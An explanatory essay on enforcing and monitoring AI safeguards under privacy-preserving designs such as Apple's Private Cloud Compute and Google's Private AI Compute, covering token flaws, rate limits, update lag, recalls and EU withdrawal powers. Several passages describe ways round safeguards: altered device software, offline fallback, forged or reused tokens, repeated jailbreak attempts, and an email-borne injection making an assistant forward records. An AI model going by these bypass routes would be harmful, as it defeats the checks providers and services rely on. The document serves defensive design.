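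### What a server can check without reading anything

Apple uses a related technique called private information retrieval. According to Apple's privacy page, dated September 14, 2026, a phone can suggest a ready-made emoji for what the user types, fetching it from a server without revealing the keyword. The phone encrypts its query, the server computes an encrypted result from the query and the database, and only the phone can read the result.

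A phone could use the same method to look up a caller's number on a long list of known scammers. The main drawback is that the server has to process the whole list for every query, because skipping an entry would reveal that the phone hadn't asked for it. This kind of lookup works for checks that protect the user but not for checks that restrain the user, because the result goes to the phone, which the user controls.

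Running a guard model on an encrypted prompt does not yet look practical. In 2025, Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its private cloud for AI. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), considers two ways to run a model without any one company seeing the user's data. The first, fully homomorphic encryption, computes directly on encrypted data but is still too slow by many orders of magnitude. In the second, several companies each compute on scrambled pieces of the data, which only a large group of them working together could reconstruct. Both methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation.

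A check that normally runs in a tenth of a second would take about 17 minutes if encryption slowed it by a factor of only 10,000.

Faster encryption alone wouldn't let the provider enforce the check, because with the usual methods only the user's device could decrypt the guard's verdict. The provider could instead run the language model under encryption too and combine the two results before returning anything, so that the user received a refusal in place of an unsafe answer. This would let the provider enforce a rule without learning who had broken it. But the language model is much larger than the guard, so it would be harder to run under encryption.

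### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead decrypts the prompt on a server, where Apple says even its own staff can't read it. Apple introduced the system in 2024 for requests too hard for the model on the phone.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested which features on a Mac with macOS 15.4 used the Private Cloud Compute servers. Proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally. Summarizing a text, turning it into a list or table, and following a custom instruction went to the server. They also found that the device's software chose in the background where each task ran, with no setting to keep everything local. Apple's privacy page now gives image generation as an example of a task that runs on the server, so the division has changed since the test.

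In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device first checks the server's attestation against a public log of software that researchers can inspect. It then encrypts the prompt so that only a small group of approved servers can read it. An outside company relays the request and hides the user's internet address from Apple. The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns an answer and deletes the user's data.

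Apple uses blind signatures to keep unauthorized users off its expensive servers without learning who sent each prompt. A blind signature lets a server sign a token without seeing it. The device hides the token's number by multiplying it by a random factor, the server signs the hidden number, and the device removes the factor from the signature.

An example with small numbers shows how this works. All arithmetic is modulo 33, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. The server signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, which should return the original number. Suppose the device's token is 4 and its random factor is 5.

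1. The device computes 4 × 5³ = 500, whose remainder is 5, and sends 5 to the server.
2. The server computes 5⁷, whose remainder is 14, and returns 14.
3. The device divides 14 by 5, which modulo 33 means multiplying by 20, and gets 16.

16 is a valid signature on 4, since 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. The server has seen only 5 and 14, so it can't link 4 and 16 to the device it signed them for when someone later presents them. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

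Apple issues tokens in two stages. Each device proves that it is genuine Apple hardware and receives a long-lived token. It then exchanges that token for batches of single-use tokens and uses one for each request. *Rate-Limited Tokens*, a 2024 draft published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that basic anonymous tokens don't let the server that accepts them limit an individual client's use. Apple therefore counts the single-use tokens when it issues them. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a daily limit of several million tokens of text per user.

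### Apple's models on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute beyond its own hardware to Google's data centers for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use. Google Cloud lists the hardware there as Intel processors with the TDX trusted execution environment, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in confidential-computing mode, and Google's own Titan security chip.

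Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the privacy requirements haven't changed and that Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, which is sensible given the record of attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected hardware. It also keeps a tamper-evident register of the machines and requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data.

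The service was still a preview in July, and Apple was phasing in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own servers running alongside Google's. The updated security guide is due later in the year, so outsiders do not have a detailed account yet.

For Apple as a model developer, the arrangement has an advantage over every scheme for hiding weights on a phone, because the user never gets the hardware that holds them. Apple publishes the servers' software for inspection, but Dittmar and colleagues note that the models running on the servers aren't openly accessible. Taking a phone apart reveals neither the server model's weights nor any guard model that runs beside it.

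### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Two early uses on Pixel phones are Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries of voice recordings in more languages (Yagnik, 2025, *Private AI Compute*). The model runs on Google's own AI chips, and the surrounding programs run in trusted execution environments on AMD processors.

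In the system Anderson and colleagues describe, the filter runs on a separate group of servers, the AI Safety Modules, which are also inside trusted execution environments. After the model writes an answer, these servers check that it complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material. The answer reaches the phone only after this check, so the phone's owner can't skip it.

A provider can filter content on a server without collecting it. The filter checks the prompt or the answer, acts on it and then deletes it.

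The two systems require users to trust the company to different degrees. Apple publishes the software its servers run, although Dittmar and colleagues complain that outsiders can't rebuild it from source code to check that they match. At launch, Google published only fingerprints of its software, and when NCC Group reviewed the system, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify anything. The reviewers concluded that a rogue employee would find it very hard to read users' data, but that Google as a whole could still do it. They considered this unavoidable for a company that designs and builds the hardware. Google promised to let outside experts inspect more in later releases.

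### Finding misuse without keeping prompts

When an ordinary AI provider discovers a new jailbreak, it can search recent prompts for it, find the accounts that used it and read what else they asked. It can also notice when someone asks many slightly different versions of the same dangerous question.

Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute can't do that with the data they keep.

| | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute |
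|---|---|---|
| What happens to prompts and answers | The server deletes them after responding | The server discards them when the session ends |
| What the company can still see | Approximate size, the features used and the duration of a request | Anonymous statistics about many users together |
| How it limits use | Apple limits how many single-use tokens a device gets | A separate server limits the anonymous tokens that each device gets |
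| How it can exclude a device | It can block the device's long-lived token | It can revoke the device's certificate |

The two companies say little about detecting misuse of the model itself. Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple includes the long-lived token in each encrypted request so that its servers could one day use it against abuse but, according to its documentation, hasn't implemented this. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) covers device checks, rate limits and the detection of attacks on the service, but describes no review of prompts for misuse. Anderson and colleagues report that Google can't tell from its sessions whether two requests came from the same user.

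Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the ways to phrase a dangerous question, and each attempt is independent. If an ordinary provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting past the filter at least once. With forty attempts, the chance is 87%. If an anonymous service allows 3 million tokens a day and each attempt uses 1,000, the attacker gets 3,000 attempts a day, and at least one is almost certain to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and the filter may block every phrasing of some questions, but a rate limit high enough for ordinary users still gives attackers many attempts.

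A provider could recover some of this without reading anyone's prompts. The software inside the protected server could count blocked requests for each long-lived token and stop serving any token that reached ten. Apple would learn that a device had broken the rules, but not whose device it was or what the user had asked. Users would lose a little anonymity, because the server would have to link requests from the same device. That loss seems justified for a model that can do serious harm, but unnecessary for one that summarizes emails.

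To ban devices for misuse, Apple would first need tokens that work properly. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's servers accepted long-lived tokens without checking their signatures, so an attacker could have evaded a future ban by altering them. Some single-use tokens worked between two and five times. Zhou and colleagues showed that tokens stolen from one Mac worked on another and used up the victim's daily allowance. Apple confirmed the flaw and fixed it in macOS 26.2. If Apple had been banning devices for misuse before that fix, a thief could have got the victim banned.

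Google's limits rely on secret keys that manufacturers build into phones, and Anderson and colleagues warn that a determined attacker might extract a key and send unlimited requests. The researchers also found that a malicious app could use up a phone's quota and make the phone's owner look like an abuser.

### Which requests should go to the server?

Sending hard requests to the server works even if the user objects, because someone who alters a phone to keep a hard request local gets the small model's poorer answer.

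Routing requests to the server based on risk is much less secure, because software on the device has to recognize the risk, and the owner can change that software to report every request as harmless. Developers should therefore use this routing to give ordinary users a better check, but assume that a determined owner can get any answer the local model can give.

Requests to the server also may not come from the app it was built for. Dittmar and colleagues turned off some of a Mac's built-in protections and sent their own prompts to Apple's server model, and even built a chatbot, when Apple gave outside developers no way to use the model. The Mac enforced the restriction on which programs could send requests, so the Mac's owner could remove it. Any rule about what the server model may write therefore has to be enforced on the server.

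A user who is offline can't reach the server model or its filter. Many apps will then fall back on the local model, which is convenient. But if an app sends sensitive questions to the server for a stricter check and answers them locally when offline, anyone can avoid the check by switching on airplane mode. The app should instead wait for a connection before answering those questions.

### Guarding accounts, tools and money

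A model that books flights or pays bills has to send requests to the airline's or bank's server. The server's operator can check each request regardless of which model produced it, even if the device's owner has deleted every filter on the device.

An email provider could let an assistant on a user's phone read messages and save drafts, but not send anything. If a malicious email causes the model to try to forward the user's tax records to a stranger, the provider's server refuses the request. The server can enforce this limit because it stores the mailbox and sends the mail. An instruction in the assistant's system prompt would be less reliable, because the model might not follow it.

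Services can limit what an assistant does more easily than what it says. A payment service that lets the assistant spend at most $50 a day limits losses to that amount, even if an attacker controls the model's output. A hospital could likewise let an assistant fetch only the records of patients its user is treating, and no more than 20 an hour. Neither service has to judge the model's reasoning or see the conversation that led to the request.

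Both services have to be careful about what they accept as proof. If the device sends a message saying that the user approved a payment, altered software can send the same message without asking the user. The bank should get the approval itself, for example through its own app on another device. It should also tie the assistant's permission to a key in the phone's protected hardware, so that a thief can't simply copy the permission to another machine, the way researchers copied Apple's tokens.

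If the phone goes offline, the payment doesn't happen, which is the safe outcome. But once the assistant has downloaded a medical record, the hospital can't stop a modified device from copying it, so the hospital should send only what the task needs.

This kind of control covers what a model does, but not most of what it writes. A model can write instructions for making a poison without using any account or payment, and a threatening letter requires one only when someone sends it. Each service also controls only its own resources, so a model blocked by one search engine can use another.

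### Who gets Astra's cyber capabilities?

The provider of a hosted model can decide who gets which capabilities. The clearest example is OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one level above "High". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

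OpenAI began the wider release two days later. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and apply less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak program.

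So a security researcher and an ordinary subscriber can type the same question and get different treatment based on their accounts. OpenAI can start with a few testers, watch what happens, and then admit more people or tighten the rules. This works only because every request must reach a server OpenAI controls. If it had put Astra's weights on customers' computers, any customer could have trained the refusals away, and once one copy leaked, a list of approved testers would no longer have limited who could use the model.

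Staged access still has gaps. An approved tester can misuse the model or lose a password, and an unapproved user may find a prompt that gets past the public version's safeguards. OpenAI also bases its decisions partly on what applicants say about themselves, and an applicant can invent a company or borrow an identity. Identity checks can make this harder but not impossible. Customers who are offline get no access, which is a drawback for defenders who deliberately keep their networks disconnected from the internet.

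Staged access would be harder to combine with the anonymity of Private Cloud Compute. An anonymous token could prove that its holder is an approved tester without revealing which one. But if that tester used the model to break into a hospital's network, OpenAI would have no record connecting the prompts to a person. For capabilities this dangerous, the provider has good reason to require a named account and keep logs. Users who need privacy for other work can use a different model.

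## How are safeguards on devices updated, monitored and withdrawn?

OpenAI can tighten the filters around GPT-6 Astra on its servers, and the new version applies from the next request. Fixing a filter on phones takes longer because the developer has to publish a release, and each phone then has to connect, download it and install it. Some phones never will, because they are rarely online, too old for the new release, or owned by someone who prefers the old filter.

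How much the delay matters depends on the filter's purpose. Users who want scam warnings have good reason to install an update that improves them, but users whom a filter restrains can decline the update, which takes no technical skill.

### How Chrome manages Gemini Nano

Google says Chrome normally starts downloading Gemini Nano when a page first calls a feature that needs the model, such as the summarizer. Installing Chrome doesn't by itself install the model. After testing the graphics processor, Chrome downloads a larger or smaller variant, or runs the model on the main processor if the computer meets separate requirements. A computer that meets none of the requirements gets no model.

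The download continues if the user closes the tab. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes when they reopen it, as long as they do so within 30 days.

Chrome checks for a new version of the model when the browser starts. It downloads the new version in the background while pages keep using the old one, then switches without a restart. Each update is a complete new model, because the weights can differ a lot between versions and working out the changes in such large files is slow. An update of about 4 GB takes 11 minutes on a 50-megabit connection and almost two hours on a 5-megabit one.

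Someone who never closes the browser may go weeks without a check for updates. A page's code also can't detect which version is installed, so site developers who know of a flaw in an old version can't easily block users who still have it.

Chrome can replace smaller components sooner than the base model. It checks daily for new LoRA weights, which adapt Gemini Nano to tasks such as proofreading. According to Island, Chrome also downloads its prompt templates and small classifiers separately from the language model. Google can correct one of these components without making users download 4 GB, but they must download the whole model file to get new refusal training in the base model.

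Chrome deletes its on-device model, Gemini Nano, if free disk space falls below a threshold, if a company's policy turns the feature off, or if the computer has gone 30 days without meeting the conditions for keeping the model. Those conditions may include how much the websites a user visits call the model. Chrome can delete the model in the middle of a session, and the model doesn't return until a page requests it again. A website that uses Gemini Nano as a safety check can therefore lose the check without warning, and should then wait for the model to return or run the check on a server.

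### Which Apple safeguards wait for a system release

Apple's on-device language model changes when a user updates the operating system, as Apple told developers for both iOS 26.4 and iOS 27. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's weights, so they change at the same time.

Apple can update the guard models sooner. *llm.codes vs Apple Documentation* (dive, 2025) contains a copy of Apple's documentation for a test release, which a programmer saved in June 2025. In it, Apple reserves the right to update the guardrails at any time outside the regular schedule, for example when a reported problem needs a fast response. But Apple doesn't always use this faster route. iOS 26.4 included improved guardrails and the protections that followed RSAC's October 2025 report.

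App developers have a similar choice for their own safeguards. A list of blocked words inside the app changes only when the user updates the app. Apple suggests keeping the list on a server instead, so the app can download the latest version whenever it is online.

| Safeguard | How a fix arrives |
|---|---|
| Apple's language model, with its refusal training | With a system release |
| Apple's guard models | With a system release, or separately |
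| An app's instructions and built-in word list | With an app update |
| A word list on the app developer's server | When the app next downloads it |
| Gemini Nano | After Chrome starts and downloads the new model |
| LoRA weights for Gemini Nano | After Chrome's daily check |

Updates can also cause problems, and they are hard to reverse on a device. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer reported that their app, which builds dashboards about a chosen topic, had worked well on iOS 26.3, but that on iOS 26.4 the model refused almost every topic, even "MIT Innovation". Another developer with the same problem switched the affected features to a custom model. A server's operator could have restored the old model within minutes, but these developers had to rewrite their prompts or wait for another release.

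Old and new safeguards also remain in use on different devices for months. While Apple was testing iOS 27, the developer of a journaling app reported on Apple's forum that the new model refused legitimate prompts but the app worked flawlessly on iOS 26 devices. App developers have to test against both versions because some customers will have each.

### How many phones keep the old filter after a month?

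If a fix comes only with a major system release, most devices may still lack it weeks later. Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, but until October 8 it listed the update less prominently for people on iOS 26, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). In early November, about seven weeks after the release, 16.3% of iPhones had iOS 27, according to data from the analytics company TelemetryDeck reported in Dotekomanie.cz's *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (2026).

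If adoption had risen in a straight line, about 10% of iPhones would have had iOS 27 after 30 days:

16.3% × 30 ÷ 49 ≈ 10%

That leaves 90% with the old filter. The true figure may be higher, because Apple didn't promote the update for most of that month.

The November figure is uncertain. A month later, *iOS 27 přebírá vedení* (Dotekomanie.cz, 2026) put iOS 27 at 60.7% and reported a rise of 24.3 percentage points, which would make the November figure 36.4%, not 16.3%. Using 36.4%, the same calculation gives 78% of iPhones still on the old filter after 30 days. So roughly eight or nine in ten phones would still lack the fix after a month, and about four in ten after two and a half months.

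Apple's own figures are better for measuring long-term adoption of updates. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) gives them for February 12, 150 days after the release of iOS 26, and MacRumors gives them for June 7, 265 days after the release.

| iPhones without iOS 26 | After 150 days | After 265 days |
|---|---|---|
| All iPhones | 34% | 21% |
| iPhones introduced in the last four years | 26% | 14% |

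The second row is the better guide to AI safeguards because Apple's AI features need an iPhone 15 Pro or later (iClarified, 2026). Apple counted only phones that used its App Store on the chosen day, so it probably missed many that are seldom online, which are the least likely to have a recent fix.

Apple's adoption figures cover only major system versions, so they don't apply to fixes that Apple sends separately or puts in minor updates, which may spread much faster. Comparable figures for Gemini Nano don't seem to be public.

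To see what the delay does to safety, suppose a known jailbreak gets past the old filter in 50% of attempts and past the new one in 5%. On a server, the success rate falls to 5% as soon as the operator installs the fix. If 90% of phones still have the old filter after a month, and attempts are spread evenly among phones, the rate is:

0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 5% = 45.5%

With 14% of phones still on the old filter, the jailbreak would succeed 11.3% of the time if attempts were spread evenly across phones. Attempts will be more common on phones with the old filter, where the success rate is still 50%, because the people who most want the jailbreak to work have the most reason to keep that filter.

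### Finding problems without seeing prompts

A provider can fix only the problems it knows about. When prompts stay on the device, it can't search them for misuse or count how often a filter blocks harmless text. It has three partial substitutes for this monitoring.

Apple tells developers to give people a way to report harmful content, and offers a tool that packages a conversation for Apple to examine. When the dashboard app failed, Apple's staff had to ask the app's developer for the prompt, the tools the model could use and an example of a request that should have worked. If the model had run on a server that kept logs, they could have looked these up themselves.

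User reports are a good way to find false alarms but a poor way to find misuse. Someone with a broken app has a strong reason to complain, but a person who gets instructions for making a poison won't report that the filter failed, and a person who falls for a scam may never learn that the phone should have warned them.

A provider could also count blocked requests without collecting their text. Chrome already collects similar counts. It records when a page uses a particular browser feature, and Google publishes daily totals from users who have this reporting turned on, according to *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026).

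Even a bare count can reveal something about a person, so the device can add random errors before sending it. Suppose each phone reports whether its guard model blocked anything that day. It sends the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%, so no single report proves anything about its owner. If p is the true share of phones with a block, the share that report one is:

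s = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The provider can reverse this to get p = 2s − 0.5. If 25.5% of phones report a block, the provider estimates that 1% really had one.

With a million phones, the random error in that estimate is typically about 0.09 percentage points, small enough for the estimate to be useful. With 10,000 phones, it is about 0.9 points, almost as large as the 1% itself. A new attack that triggers the guard on only 100 of a million phones would be indistinguishable from random error, because 100 phones are 0.01% of the group, about a ninth of the typical error.

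A count of blocked requests leaves out whatever the guard missed, because a successful jailbreak looks like an ordinary answer. Collecting data from more phones can reduce the noise in the count, but it can't fill this gap. A rise in blocked requests could come from an attack, a bad update or a popular new app. Users who turn off reporting are missing from the total, and an owner who has altered the device can send false reports.

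Finally, the provider can test the safeguards on its own devices, where it can read everything. Apple advises developers to rerun all their test prompts whenever the model changes, and regularly in between because the guardrails can change separately. In their talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Kery and Chu (2025) suggest building a tool that automatically sends the prompts through the whole feature.

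Testing is the only one of the three methods that can show what a filter lets through, but it covers only attacks that the testers thought of. It also gets expensive, because three system versions, two models and fifteen languages make 90 combinations, before counting the different instructions that each app gives the model. A provider that doesn't receive users' prompts should pay outsiders to look for holes in its filters, since it won't find many by waiting for reports.

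### Taking a model back

Some flaws are so serious that a provider has to withdraw the model before a fix is ready. A provider can switch off a model on its own server for everyone at once, but its ability to disable copies on users' devices depends on how much control it kept over those copies.

| Where the model runs | Can the provider stop new use? | Can it remove copies people already have? |
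|---|---|---|
| The provider's server | Yes | Users have no copies |
| A browser's shared model | Yes, by ending downloads | Mostly, when the browser next connects |
| An app's own model | Yes, by removing the app from stores | Only if the user installs an update that deletes it |
| Open weights | Only on download pages it controls | No |

Google's account of Chrome doesn't list a safety recall among the reasons for deleting Gemini Nano. But the browser can already delete the model for other reasons, so Google could presumably add a recall. It would work for nearly all ordinary users, but not for someone who had copied the weights to another folder or kept an old version of Chrome on a computer that never went online.

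A developer who ships encrypted weights for use in a TEE could go further and give each device a decryption key that expires after, say, 30 days. The device would have to connect to renew its key, so nobody could keep using the model by staying offline. The TEE would need a clock that the owner couldn't set back, and people who work offline for long periods would lose the model even if nothing was wrong with it. That seems too disruptive for an email assistant, but it could be reasonable for a model with more dangerous abilities.

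Open weights offer no such control, and many people want them for that reason. A researcher who has built a study on a published model needs it to stay available, and a hospital that runs a model locally doesn't want an outside company to be able to turn it off.

### What the European Commission can order

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. These models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of tasks.

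*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to take steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action, with restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures.

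The Commission can use these powers only where "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Under the Act, systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, so a small model that rewrites emails is unlikely to be a target.

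Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers models that a business supplies in the EU, whether or not it charges for them. A company that publishes open weights as part of its business could therefore have to stop offering them in the EU.

In ordinary product regulation, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall also covers products that customers already have. The provider of a hosted model could carry out either by blocking European users. Google could do much the same with a model in Chrome, but it could not reach copies that people had saved elsewhere.

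For open weights, a recall could achieve little more than a withdrawal. The provider could take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but Article 93 is addressed to providers, which doesn't include someone who has only downloaded the weights to a laptop. The provider also can't delete those downloaded copies remotely. A site outside the EU could keep offering the weights, including to people in Europe. If the Commission wants to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation, it has to act before the developer publishes the weights.
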